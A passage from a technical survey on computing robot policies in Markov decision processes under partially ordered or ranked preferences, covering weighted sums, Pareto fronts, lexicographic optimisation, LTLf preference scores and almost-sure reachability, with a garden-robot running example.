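Rahmani and colleagues computed policies for 1,000 random weight vectors under each of the three orders. With reliable motion, the MDP has 10,460 states and 280,643 transitions, and the product has 36,649 states and 946,467 transitions. With unreliable motion, the numbers of states are the same, but the product has 2,628,508 transitions. Building both models took about five seconds in either case.

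For each order, none of the 1,000 policies dominated another. Positive weights guarantee this, so the check tests the program but could not detect an error in the garden model, for instance. The table shows six of the policies for the weak order with reliable motion.

| Weights on {p1}, {p1, p2}, {p1, p3} | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141, 0.541, 0.318 | 0.068 | 0.806 | 0.119 | 0.007 |
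| 0.466, 0.412, 0.122 | 0.110 | 0.689 | 0.181 | 0.020 |
| 0.207, 0.484, 0.309 | 0.201 | 0.357 | 0.432 | 0.010 |
| 0.742, 0.208, 0.050 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.547 | 0.021 |
| 0.213, 0.395, 0.392 | 0.240 | 0.067 | 0.685 | 0.008 |
| 0.428, 0.223, 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.011 | 0.741 | 0.009 |

Even a weight of 0.742 on {p1} does not raise the probability of p1 above 0.240, because the bird and rain prevent any policy from doing better. In the fifth row, p2 and p3 have almost the same score, yet the robot ends in p3 about ten times as often. Rahmani and colleagues attribute this to p3's role as a fallback, since the robot can reach the tulips in seven steps and then try for p1 with the remaining charge.

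Unreliable motion changes the result drastically. The next table uses equal weights throughout.

| Motion | Order | Score of p2 and of p3 | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | weak | 1/3 | 0.241 | 0.053 | 0.699 | 0.007 |
| Reliable | strong | 1/2 | 0.241 | 0.053 | 0.699 | 0.007 |
| Reliable | weak* | 2/3 | 0.241 | 0.053 | 0.699 | 0.007 |
| Unreliable | weak | 1/3 | 0.008 | 0.821 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
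| Unreliable | strong | 1/2 | 0.002 | 0.931 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Unreliable | weak* | 2/3 | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

Under the weak order, the most likely outcome changes from p3, with probability 0.699, to p2, with probability 0.821. Rahmani and colleagues call the new policies more conservative and explain that unreliable motion makes p3, and p1 with it, much harder to reach, so aiming for p2, which is likely to succeed, becomes the better choice. But equal weights also give p2 and p3 the same score, so the solver can exchange one for the other without changing the total, although Bob never said they were equally good.

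The scores also explain why the three orders differ when motion is unreliable. As the score of the middle outcomes rises from 1/3 to 2/3, a policy gains less by trying for p1 and more by avoiding p4. The scores differ because "equal weights" means something different under each order. Under the strong order, weights of 1/2 on {p1} and 1/6 on each of the other objectives would give p2 and p3 a score of 1/3, as equal weights do under the weak order.

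The 2026 journal version by Rahmani and colleagues adds a second case study, also on robot motion planning.

### Who should set the weights

All six policies for reliable motion count as most preferred, although their probability of p2 ranges from 0.011 to 0.806. The theorem gives no reason to choose one over another, so whoever sets the weights chooses among them for Bob.

Equal weights are not neutral, because they treat p2 and p3 as equally good and make the scores depend on how finely Bob describes his outcomes. Suppose he splits p2 into "daisies first" and "orchids first", and leaves both incomparable with each other and with p3. The weak order then has four objectives instead of three, and equal weights reduce the score of every middle outcome from 1/3 to 1/4. This makes trying for p1 more attractive, although Bob has only added a distinction.

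It is better to show Bob a few policies with their outcome probabilities and let him choose. Even if he cannot rank p2 against p3, he may prefer the last of the six policies in the table to the first, because it raises his chance of p1 from 0.068 to 0.239. If nobody can ask him, the designer has to choose the weights, and should record them with the policy and test nearby weights. Rahmani and colleagues report another policy with weights 0.134, 0.519 and 0.347, which differ by less than 0.08 from those in the third row. It ends in p2 with probability 0.465 instead of 0.357, which makes p2 more likely than p3.

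### Deterministic policies

Suppose there are two objectives and three deterministic policies, with values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None of the three dominates another. With weights w and 1 − w, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Since either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, no choice of weights selects the third policy.

If the robot may randomise, missing the third policy does not matter, because tossing a fair coin between the first two gives the values (0.5, 0.5), which are better than the third policy's (0.4, 0.4). But if the policy must be deterministic, the third may be the only acceptable compromise, and weighted sums cannot find it.

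Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, gives an even simpler example, in which a policy chooses once between two destinations and must reach each with probability at least one half. A deterministic policy fails because it always goes to the same destination, but choosing by coin toss meets the requirement. Randour and Main proved that, for all objectives with finite expected values, the achievable values are exactly the averages of the values of deterministic policies. With N objectives, averaging over N + 1 deterministic policies is enough.

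A robot can therefore draw one deterministic policy before it sets off and follow it for the whole run. This may be easier to accept than a policy that randomises at every step, because an engineer can inspect each of the few policies the robot might follow. Randour notes a general preference for controllers that use no randomness and little memory, since they are easier to understand and cheaper to build and maintain.

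Memory can sometimes replace randomness. Randour describes a commuter who tries the train a fixed number of times and then takes the bike, so random train delays determine how the commuter travels. A robot in the miniature garden could use the wind in the same way. It sets off for the tulips under policy B, but switches to C if the wind holds it at the start. This policy is deterministic, yet it follows B's route in 80% of runs and C's in 20%. It ends in p1 with probability 0.36, in p2 with 0.18, in p3 with 0.24 and in p4 with 0.22. The product does not record whether the wind has held the robot, so the policy needs one extra bit of memory. Unlike a coin toss, which can be given any probability, chance events in the environment provide only certain ones.

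Finding one undominated deterministic policy is easy, because value iteration with positive weights returns one. Deciding whether some deterministic memoryless policy meets given thresholds is NP-complete, even with two objectives. The problem is in NP because a proposed policy can be checked by solving linear equations. It is NP-hard by reduction from the NP-complete partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

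Let the numbers be a_1, …, a_n with sum S. Suppose the wind carries the robot to flower bed i with probability a_i/S, and in each bed the robot can end its run in outcome x or y. A deterministic policy that reaches x and y with probability one half each must divide the numbers into two groups with equal sums, whereas a randomised policy can choose x or y with equal probability in every bed.

Mixed-integer programming can handle the deterministic case by adding a variable d(x, a) to the visit-count program for each state and action. This variable is 1 if the policy takes action a in state x, and 0 otherwise. In every state, the variables must add up to 1, and a further constraint,

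y(x, a) ≤ M × d(x, a),

allows visits only for the chosen action. M is an upper bound on the expected number of visits to any state. In the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the number of these variables, of which the full garden could have more than 100,000.

### Approximating the Pareto front

The Pareto front consists of the values of all Pareto optimal policies. Rahmani and colleagues consider the whole front generally infeasible to compute and recommend computing part of it or approximating it. The front's corners are the values of deterministic policies, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. Choosing weights at random, as in the garden experiment, finds some of the corners but doesn't show how much of the front is missing.

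A more systematic method uses each solution to bound the front from below and above. If weights w lead to a policy with values v, then v and every average of v with values found earlier are achievable, which gives the lower bound. Since this policy is optimal for w, no policy has a weighted sum above w · v, which gives the upper bound. The method then chooses new weights where the gap between the bounds is widest, and stops when the gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

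In the miniature garden with C's route added, suppose the objectives are {p1, p2} and {p1, p3}. Policy B has values (0.45, 0.75) and C has (0.90, 0). Putting most of the weight on the second objective gives B, and putting most of it on the first gives C. The line through B and C corresponds to weights of 0.625 and 0.375, under which both policies score 0.5625. Solving again with these weights finds no policy with a higher score, so none lies above the line. The front for these two objectives is therefore the segment between B and C, and finding it took three calls to the solver.

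The number of calls rises quickly with the number of objectives. For N objectives and a tolerance of ε, an approximation may need on the order of (1/ε)^(N−1) points. The strong order can have a huge number of objectives, but n classes have only n − 1 independent probabilities, so the relevant N is at most n − 1. With ten classes, the front can have up to nine dimensions, too many to survey on a screen. It is then more practical to ask Bob for a threshold, solve one linear program and show him the result.

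### Tools and faster linear programming

Rahmani and colleagues' online tool builds only the preference automaton, and they solved the garden problem with Python code. In principle, any solver that finds Pareto optimal policies can compute a policy from the product. The probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm can optimise one reachability objective subject to thresholds on others, and can approximate a Pareto front. Using either for Bob's preference requires encoding the product in its input language and labelling the end states of each objective.

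In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-discovered algorithm that improves the theoretical guarantee for the linear program. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier polynomial-time methods were only weakly polynomial, meaning that their bound on the number of arithmetic operations grew with the number of bits in the data. Writing the chance of rain as 0.2000317 instead of 0.2 could raise the bound, even with the same number of equations and variables. The bound for a strongly polynomial algorithm depends only on the numbers of equations and variables. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, dates the release to 24 November.

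Previously, such algorithms existed only for special classes of linear programs. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2024) covered the class in which every row of coefficients has at most two non-zero entries, or every column does. Visit-count programs are usually not in this class. In the miniature garden, the column for the variable for setting off for the tulips has three non-zero entries, in the constraints for the start, the tulips and the daisies. The row for the tulips constraint also has three, for f, l and g.

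The new algorithm therefore finds one Pareto optimal policy in strongly polynomial time, with or without thresholds, once the product has been built. It does not make the product smaller, reduce the number of corners on the Pareto front, or remove the difficulty of requiring a deterministic policy. Despite its better worst-case bound, it may also be no faster than existing solvers in practice.

OpenAI's release also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the simplex method, a widely used way to solve linear programs. The textbook form of this method moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polyhedron. Huiberts explains that some polyhedra have corners so far apart that this form cannot run in polynomial time, but that practical solvers work differently. The corners of the polyhedra defined by the flow constraints are not so far apart. Each corner corresponds to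 a deterministic policy, and changing the action in a single state either follows one edge or leaves the corner unchanged. Moving between any two corners therefore needs at most as many steps as there are states, although this argument no longer applies once thresholds add constraints.

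## Computing a policy for ranked or prioritised goals

Suppose Bob now decides that p2 is better than p3. His outcomes then form a single ranked list, and a planner can use methods that need neither user-supplied weights nor a Pareto front. It must still determine how far to lower the chance of one outcome to raise the chance of another. Lexicographic optimisation never accepts a loss on a higher goal for the sake of a lower one. The alternative is to score each run by how far down the list its outcome is, and to look for the policy with the lowest expected score. In the miniature garden, lexicographic optimisation picks policy B, which flies on from the tulips to the daisies, whereas scoring picks policy C, which visits the daisies and then the orchids.

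### One goal at a time

Number the goals from 1 to n in order of importance, and let Z_i be the set of end states of the product MDP that count as achieving goal i. The algorithm works through the list:

1. For each state x, compute V_1(x), the highest probability with which any policy reaches Z_1 from x.
2. In each state x, delete every action a for which the sum over x′ of T(x, a, x′) × V_1(x′) is less than V_1(x).
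3. Repeat both steps for goal 2 in the reduced MDP, then for goal 3, and so on.
4. After goal n, pick any remaining action in each state.

If every run ends, the deletions for goal 1 leave exactly the policies that are optimal for it. The remaining actions keep the expected value of V_1 constant. At the end of a run, V_1 is 1 in Z_1 and 0 elsewhere, so its expected value is then the probability of achieving the goal, which must equal V_1 at the start. If a policy sometimes takes a deleted action, this expected value falls, and no later action can raise it. The same argument applies to each later goal. The algorithm solves one ordinary reachability problem per goal, so it runs in polynomial time, and the policy it returns is deterministic and memoryless on the product.

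In the miniature garden, V_1 for p1 is 0.6 at the tulips and 0.45 at the start. C's route and landing at the tulips both have value 0, so the algorithm deletes them, leaving only B. Bob's views on p2, p3 and p4 don't affect the result.

### Optimal actions that lead nowhere

If runs might never end, the deletions may not remove enough actions. Suppose the robot can hover at the start without using charge. After hovering, it can still reach p1 with probability 0.45, so hovering passes the test in step 2. But a robot that hovers forever never reaches p1, even though each action it takes is optimal.

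Keeping only the actions that are optimal for the top goal may not protect that goal, especially when the next goal is to avoid something. *Stochastic games with lexicographic objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the top goal is to reach a target and the next is to stay out of an unsafe region. In one state, the player can either take an action that reaches the target with probability 1/2 and stays safe with probability 1/4, or follow a loop back to the same state. Going round the loop once does not lower the chance of reaching the target, so the algorithm keeps that option. Looping forever is certain to stay safe but never reaches the target, so a planner that optimised safety over the remaining actions would loop forever and fail the top goal.

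Chatterjee and colleagues prove what is missing. A deterministic memoryless policy is lexicographically optimal exactly when it takes only optimal actions and also reaches, with probability one, a state where it has either hit a target or lost all chance of hitting any. They call this having "tried everything". Their algorithm enforces the condition in two ways:

- For a goal of avoidance, it computes the best chance of staying safe from each of these final states and treats that chance as a prize. It then maximises the expected prize on arrival. A player who loops forever never arrives and collects nothing.
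- For a goal of reaching something, it changes the policy only in states where the new goal has a positive chance. Elsewhere it keeps the earlier actions, which still lead towards the earlier goals.

With n goals, m of them about avoidance, the algorithm needs n + m calls to a solver for single goals.

The same problem arises when the lower priority is speed. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty et al., 2023) studies a robot that has to cross a frozen lake to a target without falling into a hole, and that slips sideways in 20% of its moves. On one map, the model checker Storm returned a policy that had the highest possible chance of success but took 345 steps on average when it succeeded, because the robot wandered around one part of the lake until it happened to slip out. Another policy with the same chance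 of success took only 34 steps.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues find the faster policy by deleting the suboptimal actions and multiplying each remaining probability T(x, a, x′) by V(x′)/V(x). The new probabilities describe the runs that succeed. A policy reaches the target with probability one in the new model exactly when it is optimal in the original. A policy that may loop forever has an infinite expected number of steps, so minimising that number also removes the useless loops. On 100 random 10-by-10 maps, Storm's policy took at least twice as many steps as necessary in nine out of ten maps, and at least 1,000 times as many in 23 maps. Storm was not set to minimise steps, so this is not a fault in the tool, but it shows how much optimal policies can differ in speed.

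Loops do no harm if the top-priority goal is to avoid something. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that, in this case, a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only optimal actions.

### Opponents and rules without exceptions

The bird in Bob's garden moves at random. If it deliberately got in the way, the model would be a stochastic game, in which a second player tries to make the result worse. Chatterjee and colleagues designed their algorithm for such games. They prove that the best lexicographic result does not depend on which player commits to a strategy first. Who commits first can matter when there are several goals with no priority order. As of 2023, it was not known whether any algorithm could solve games with such goals in general, even if every goal is only to reach some set of states.

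If reaching a goal does not end the run, a strategy also has to track which goals it has already met. This takes up to 2ⁿ − 1 memory states for n goals, and the problem becomes PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. For goals in LTLf, the automaton already stores this information, so the difficulty appears instead in the larger product of the MDP and the automaton. A good strategy may also achieve a less important goal first if it lies on the way to a more important one, because priority does not fix the order in which goals are met.

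Chatterjee and colleagues implemented the algorithm in PRISM-games, a model checker for stochastic games. The table gives the largest version of each of three of their models. "Separate" is the total time for solving each goal on its own.

| Model | Goals in order | States | Lexicographic | Separate | Actions per state, before and after goal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice game | win; draw | 96,295 | 3 s | 2 s | 1.48, 1.48 |
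| Rescue robot | save a person; avoid damage | 400,000 | 548 s | 435 s | 2.52, 1.01 |
| Intruder | avoid an observer; leave; find treasure | 1,436,404 | 281 s | 172 s | 2.13, 1.51 |

Priorities add little to the computing time. The last column is more revealing. Once the rescue robot has maximised its chance of saving the person, it has almost no choices left, so its second goal hardly affects what it does. (The solver was approximate, and small numerical errors can make the algorithm delete an action that is really tied for best.)

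A lexicographic optimum may not exist when a policy must also satisfy a condition on every possible run, even runs with probability zero. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (Berthon, Katoen and Winkler, 2024) illustrates this with a game show in which one option is a pair of dice, one red and one green. Three faces of the red die win a bike, one of them also wins a surfboard, and the other three allow another roll. The green die always wins only the surfboard. Because the show is live, the contestant must limit the number of red rolls in advance.

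Suppose the contestant wants the bike above all. Rolling the red die up to n times before turning to the green one wins the bike with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Raising n always improves the chance, but no finite n makes the bike certain, so there is no best policy. Without the condition, the contestant could keep rolling the red die and win the bike with probability one. Berthon and colleagues show how to decide whether an optimal policy exists, and how to compute one if it does, by solving polynomially many parity games, a standard kind of two-player game on a graph.

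### A language for fallbacks and priorities

*Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* takes the other approach, with scores. Its authors, Li, Rahmani and Fu, add two operators to LTLf. Ordered disjunction, written "F else G" below, means "F if possible, and failing that G". Prioritised conjunction, F & G, requires both F and G, and gives priority to how well a run satisfies F. (It is unrelated to the & in PrefLTLf.)

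Each formula has N options, which are the ways of satisfying it. A run that satisfies the formula does so to a degree k between 1 and N, where 1 is best.

| Formula | Number of options | Degree of a run that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| an LTLf formula | 1 | 1 |
| F else G | N_F + N_G | k_F if the run satisfies F, otherwise N_F + k_G |
| F & G | N_F × N_G | N_G × (k_F − 1) + k_G |

The dissatisfaction score of a run is k/(N + 1), or 1 if the run does not satisfy the formula.

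Bob's completed list, "p1 else p2 else p3 else p4", has four options, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Policy B's expected score is 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.47, and policy C's is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44. Lower scores are better, so policy C is preferred.

With prioritised conjunction, Bob could build the ranking from two concerns instead:

(tulips first else some other kind first) & (at least two kinds else one kind).

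This formula also has four options. A run in p1 has degree 1, one in p3 has degree 2, and one in p2 has degree 3. Doing only daisies or only orchids has degree 4, and doing nothing fails. Swapping the two halves would put p2 above p3. So the operator completes Bob's original ranking, but only because he has to decide which concern comes first. The language cannot leave two options incomparable. It allows negation only inside LTLf formulas, because "not (flight else train)" could mean that the two are equally good, that they are incomparable, or that the train is better.

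Under prioritised conjunction, a run that satisfies F perfectly but fails G has a score of 1, the same as a run that satisfies neither. A user who wants to give credit for F alone has to write "(F & G) else F".

### From degrees to rewards

A weighted automaton calculates the degree of a run as the total weight of its transitions. Li, Rahmani and Fu start with a DFA for each LTLf formula and add a marker that the automaton reads when the run ends. Only transitions that read this marker can have a nonzero weight. For a single formula, that weight is 1 if the transition leaves an accepting state. To combine two formulas, they run the two automata in parallel and compute the final weight from the two individual weights using the rules in the table, where 0 means failure.

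The planner forms the product of this automaton with the MDP. In this model the robot may end its run in any state, and it receives a reward only when it does so:

R = N + 1 − k if the run has degree k, and R = 0 if it fails.

In both cases, the run's score equals 1 − R/(N + 1). Averaging over all runs gives

expected reward = (N + 1) × (1 − expected score),

so a policy that maximises the expected reward minimises the expected score. This is the main theorem, and it reduces the task to a standard MDP problem. Runs that never end need no separate treatment, because they earn nothing, and a policy can replace them by stopping without losing any reward.

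Li, Rahmani and Fu tested the method on an 8-by-8 grid with three regions, a, b and c, and holes that trap the robot. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips to one side. They compared the best policy for "◇b else (◇a ∨ ◇c)" with the best policy for the ordinary disjunction ◇b ∨ ◇a ∨ ◇c, which treats all three regions alike. From most starting cells, the policy for the ranked formula was more likely to reach b, and the other policy was more likely to reach a or c. Solving each problem took at most 0.1 seconds. The comparison confirms that the ranking shifts the robot's behaviour towards the preferred region, but not that the size of the shift matches what a user would want.

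Another test joined the ranked formula, by prioritised conjunction, to a formula about sequences of regions:

◇(a ∧ ◇(b ∧ ◇c)) else (◇(a ∧ ◇c) ∨ ◇(b ∧ ◇c)).

An extra hole then blocked the way to a. Both options of the new formula require c, which the robot could no longer reach from the upper left corner, so the value of the cells there fell to zero. Every action in those cells therefore has the same value, even one that would bring the robot to b.

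### An impossible option can change the policy

The score depends on the number of goals as well as their order. Suppose a user ranks A above B above C, so their scores are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and failure scores 1. One policy always achieves B. Another achieves A with probability 0.6 and otherwise achieves nothing. The user then inserts a goal D, which no policy can achieve, between A and B.

| Policy | Score with A, B, C | Score with A, D, B, C |
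|---|---|---|
| B for certain | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| A with probability 0.6, otherwise nothing | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The planner switches from the safe policy to the gamble, even though D cannot happen and the user's preferences among A, B and C have not changed.

The reward explains the switch. A run of degree k earns N + 1 − k, which is one point for each option that it matches or beats. The expected reward is therefore

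Pr(option 1) + Pr(option 2 or better) + … + Pr(option N or better).

This is the kind of weighted sum used for partial orders, with equal weights. If D is impossible, "D or better" is the same event as A, so inserting D counts the probability of A twice. In general, achieving option k of N for certain scores the same as a gamble that gives the best option with probability (N + 1 − k)/N and otherwise nothing. For B, this break-even probability is 2/3 in the list of three and 1/2 in the list of four, and the gamble's 0.6 lies between them. Ten impossible options between A and B would reduce B's break-even probability to 2/13, or about 0.15.

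Such an option can arise unintentionally. The joined formula in the grid experiment has four degrees, but no run can have degree 3, because it would have to miss b and also visit a, b and c in order. A run of degree 2 therefore earns three times as much as one of degree 4, whereas it would earn only twice as much if the possible degrees were numbered 1, 2 and 3. Under the existing numbering, a policy that achieves degree 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise fails would score higher than a policy certain to achieve degree 4, but it would score lower if the degrees were renumbered.

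Removing the options that are impossible in a given MDP and renumbering the rest would not solve the problem, because an option with a one-in-a-million chance would still count in full.

### When a thousandth decides

Impossible options do not affect lexicographic optimisation. Every policy achieves them with probability 0, so the algorithm deletes nothing when it reaches them. Its weakness is that it accepts no loss on a higher-ranked goal, however small, for any gain on a lower-ranked one. For example, when goal 1 ranks above goal 2, one policy might achieve goal 1 with probability 0.600 and never achieve goal 2, while another achieves goal 1 with probability 0.599 and always achieves goal 2. The algorithm picks the first policy.

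A similar case occurs in the full garden with unreliable motion. A lexicographic comparison of the equal-weight policies for the weak and strong orders favours the weak-order policy because its chance of p1 is 0.006 higher, although its chance of p2 is 0.11 lower.

One remedy is to allow a tolerance ε on the probability of goal 1. The planner first finds the best probability v of goal 1, then maximises the probability of goal 2 among all policies that achieve goal 1 with probability at least v − ε. With ε = 0.001, it finds the policy that always achieves goal 2. A tolerance also helps when no optimal policy exists. In the game show, ten red rolls bring the probability of winning the bike within 0.001 of 1.

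Tolerances have several costs:

- **The user has to choose ε**, and the planner will use all of it for any gain, however small. With ε = 0.05, it would give up 0.05 of the chance of goal 1 to add 0.001 to the chance of goal 2.
- **Deleting actions no longer works**, because whether a policy can afford a slightly worse action depends on what it gives up elsewhere. If each of 12 steps may lose 0.001, the whole run may lose 0.012. The planner needs the linear program over expected visits instead, with a threshold for goal 1.
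- **The best policy may have to randomise.** With ε = 0.0005, it tosses a fair coin between the two policies above, which gives probabilities of 0.5995 and 0.5. Insisting on a deterministic policy brings back the NP-complete threshold problem.
- **A policy that nobody uses can change the choice.** Let ε be 0.005, let policy Q achieve the two goals with probabilities 0.595 and 0.6, and let R achieve them with 0.590 and 1. If these are the only policies, R is within the tolerance and wins. Adding a policy with probabilities 0.600 and 0 raises the threshold to 0.595, which excludes R, so the planner picks Q.

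### Why the results are undominated

Despite these weaknesses, both methods are guaranteed to return undominated policies. Dominance here is first-order dominance, since the ranking is complete. Suppose some policy dominated the lexicographic result. At the highest rank where it has the advantage, it would have a higher probability, and the two policies would have equal probabilities for every rank above. The algorithm would then not have returned the lexicographic result. The score's result is undominated because every term in the sum above has a positive weight, as with partial orders.

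In the example with A, B and C, the safe policy and the gamble are both undominated, with or without D. The guarantee therefore holds before and after the switch.

For lexicographic optimisation, the argument also requires that each run counts only towards its best goal. Suppose goal A is preferred to goal B, and two policies each achieve A with probability 0.5. The first also achieves B in exactly those runs and achieves neither goal in the rest. The second never achieves both goals in the same run, but achieves B alone with probability 0.4. An algorithm that maximises the probability of A and then that of B picks the first policy, because it achieves B with probability 0.5 rather than 0.4. If a run's rank depends only on its best goal, however, the second policy dominates the first, because it achieves A or B with probability 0.9 rather than 0.5. A planner that ranks runs in this way should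 therefore use "A or B" as its second objective.

Tolerances can also break the guarantee if policies tie on goal 2. As with other thresholds, a final step that maximises the sum of the objectives restores it, provided that each objective is the probability of reaching a given rank or better.

### Choosing between the methods

Lexicographic optimisation suits a goal that overrides the others, such as not injuring anyone. It works best when many policies tie exactly on that goal, because the lower goals can then be used to choose among them. Such ties occur if the robot can achieve the goal with certainty, and they are also common in deterministic systems, where every probability is 0 or 1. They are much rarer for a goal like p1, whose probability depends on the bird and the weather at almost every step.

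The score suits a list of fallbacks in which each step down is about equally bad. For Bob's list of four, it makes p2 for certain worth the same as a 2/3 chance of p1 with p4 otherwise, and he can check whether he agrees before relying on it. If he would accept the gamble with only a 1/3 chance of p1, the planner should use rewards that reflect his answer instead of the automatic ones. Unlike the automatic rewards, these do not change when someone adds a line to the list.

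## Guaranteeing an outcome with probability one

Some users want the best outcome they can count on, even if a riskier policy would usually do better. A policy achieves an outcome almost surely if it does so with probability one. The basic task is to find the states from which the robot can achieve a given outcome almost surely.

### Almost-sure reachability

Let T be a set of target states in the product MDP. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, give an algorithm that finds every state from which some policy reaches T with probability one:

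1. Let C, the set of candidates, contain all states.
2. Mark the states in T. Then mark any state that has an action which cannot lead outside C and which may lead to a marked state. Continue until there is nothing left to mark.
3. Replace C with the set of marked states. If C has shrunk, remove the marks and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The final set C contains the states from which some policy guarantees the outcome with probability one. In each state of C, that policy takes the action that caused the last round to mark the state.

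Suppose the robot can fly to the tulips slowly or fast. The slow move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The fast move succeeds with probability 0.99 and otherwise breaks a rotor, which ends the run. The first round marks the start state because both moves may reach the tulips. It does not mark the broken-rotor state, which is therefore removed from C. The second round uses only the slow move, because the fast move can lead outside C. By repeating the slow move, the robot reaches the tulips with probability one.

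The proof in *Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth* (2013) uses the fact that every state in the final set has a path to the target along actions that never leave the set. A robot that follows the shortest such path arrives within n steps with probability at least p, where n is the number of states and p > 0 is fixed. If it fails, it is still in the set and can try again. The probability of failing k times in a row is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows.

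The algorithm uses only the list of possible transitions, not their probabilities. If the slow move succeeded with probability 0.001, the robot would need 1,000 attempts on average instead of 1.25, but it would still arrive almost surely. But a one-in-a-billion chance that the slow move breaks a rotor would destroy the guarantee, so a guarantee computed from a model that omits a rare transition can be false. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) adapts the algorithm to models with uncertain probabilities.

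Checking a given policy is even simpler. A policy reaches the target almost surely if the target remains reachable from every state the policy can lead to (*The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes*, 2017). For a model with n states and m transitions, *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2019) reduced the time for finding a policy from the order of m × n^(2/3) to an expected time that is linear in m, up to logarithmic factors.

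### When no single goal is certain

A planner that tests each goal separately and pursues the best one that is certain can miss a better policy. Kulkarni and Fu show this with a toy example in which the user prefers both goals F2 and F3 to goal F1. In the starting state, action a is certain to reach F1. Action b is certain to reach either F2 or F3, but chance decides which. F1 is the only individual goal that is certain, so the planner picks a, although b always gives a better result.

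Testing goals separately can also overstate what a single policy can guarantee if a run can achieve several goals. Two goals may each be achievable with probability one, but only under different policies. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that deciding whether a single policy can reach each of several target sets with probability one is PSPACE-complete. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of target sets is fixed.

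### Improving on what is certain

Kulkarni and Fu's solution is to look for moves that improve the robot's prospects. Their goals are sets of states to visit, so a run cannot lose a goal that it has achieved. For each state s, let MP(s) contain the most preferred of the goals that some policy achieves almost surely from s. A move from s to s′ is

- an improvement if some goal in MP(s′) is strictly better than some goal in MP(s);
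- a weakening if some goal in MP(s) is strictly better than some goal in MP(s′).

When these sets contain several goals, a move can both improve and weaken the robot's prospects. A safe and positively improving policy never weakens them and has a positive chance of improving them. A safe and almost-surely improving policy also never weakens them, but improves them with probability one. In the toy example, MP contains only F1 at the start and only F2 or only F3 after action b, so action b is an almost-sure improvement.

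If no goal is certain at the start, MP is empty, and under a literal reading of the definition nothing counts as an improvement over it. The user therefore needs to include a lowest goal that every run satisfies, such as "nothing achieved".

To compute these policies, Kulkarni and Fu build an improvement MDP. Its states are pairs (s, m), where m is 1 if the last move was an improvement and 0 otherwise. They remove weakening moves and take the states with m = 1 as the target. A policy that reaches the target with positive probability is safe and positively improving, and one that reaches it with probability one is safe and almost-surely improving. Ordinary graph search finds the first kind, and the marking algorithm finds the second.

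The printed definition of the construction removes individual transitions, which is not enough for safety because a robot cannot choose which result of an action occurs. In their other 2022 paper, on temporal goals, Kulkarni and Fu instead disable every action that might cause a weakening, as the guarantee requires.

That paper also uses the example of a cleaning robot to show how the two kinds of policy differ. With 4 units of charge, the robot can guarantee a visit to B or E by moving west, although neither is certain on its own. With only 2 units, moving west may still bring an improvement, but no policy guarantees one.

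### The robot example

In the main example by Kulkarni and Fu, a robot collects items from six places, A to F, on a 5-by-5 grid. At first it can collect only from A, B and C. Collecting from A or B unlocks D, E and a charging station, while collecting from C unlocks E, F and the station. The user prefers D and E to A and B, prefers E and F to C, and prefers any item to none. Four cells are slippery, and a robot that enters one may stay there or slide one cell north or south.

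The robot starts in the centre with 8 units of charge and cannot guarantee reaching any particular one of A, B and C. The almost-surely improving policy moves north and then west across a slippery cell, which takes the robot to B or C. The robot then goes on to D or E, recharging as often as necessary. The policy does not start by going south because that could lead to A, and the robot might then run out of charge before a second improvement. A positively improving policy may start by going north or south.

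The MDP has 3,600 states and 18,496 transitions. The improvement MDP has twice as many states but less than twice as many transitions (35,524), because the safety condition removed 734 of the original transitions. The table shows the number of states from which each kind of policy exists.

| Improvements | Almost sure | Positive probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 768 | 926 |
| At least two | 98 | 167 |

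The algorithm first finds the states from which the robot can almost surely make one improvement. It then finds the states from which the robot can almost surely make an improvement that leaves it in one of those first states, which guarantees two improvements in total. Repeating this step gives the largest number of improvements that the robot can guarantee from each state.

However, more improvements do not necessarily lead to a better result. If one action surely leads to a top-ranked goal in a single improvement, and another reaches a middle-ranked goal in two, the second action has the higher count.

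The safety test also has a gap, because it compares only consecutive states. Suppose a is better than b, b is better than c, and d is unrelated to all three. The best certain goal could change from a to d, then to c, then to b. The first two changes are between incomparable goals and the last is an improvement, so the policy passes every test even though the robot ends with b, which is worse than a. Comparing each state with the starting state would prevent this, but would require a separate computation for each possible MP set at the start.

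Goals in a ranked list do not have this problem. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* computes strategies that guarantee as many tiers as possible at every moment, and more if the environment's behaviour allows it. This takes time quadratic in the number of tiers.

### Searching by rank

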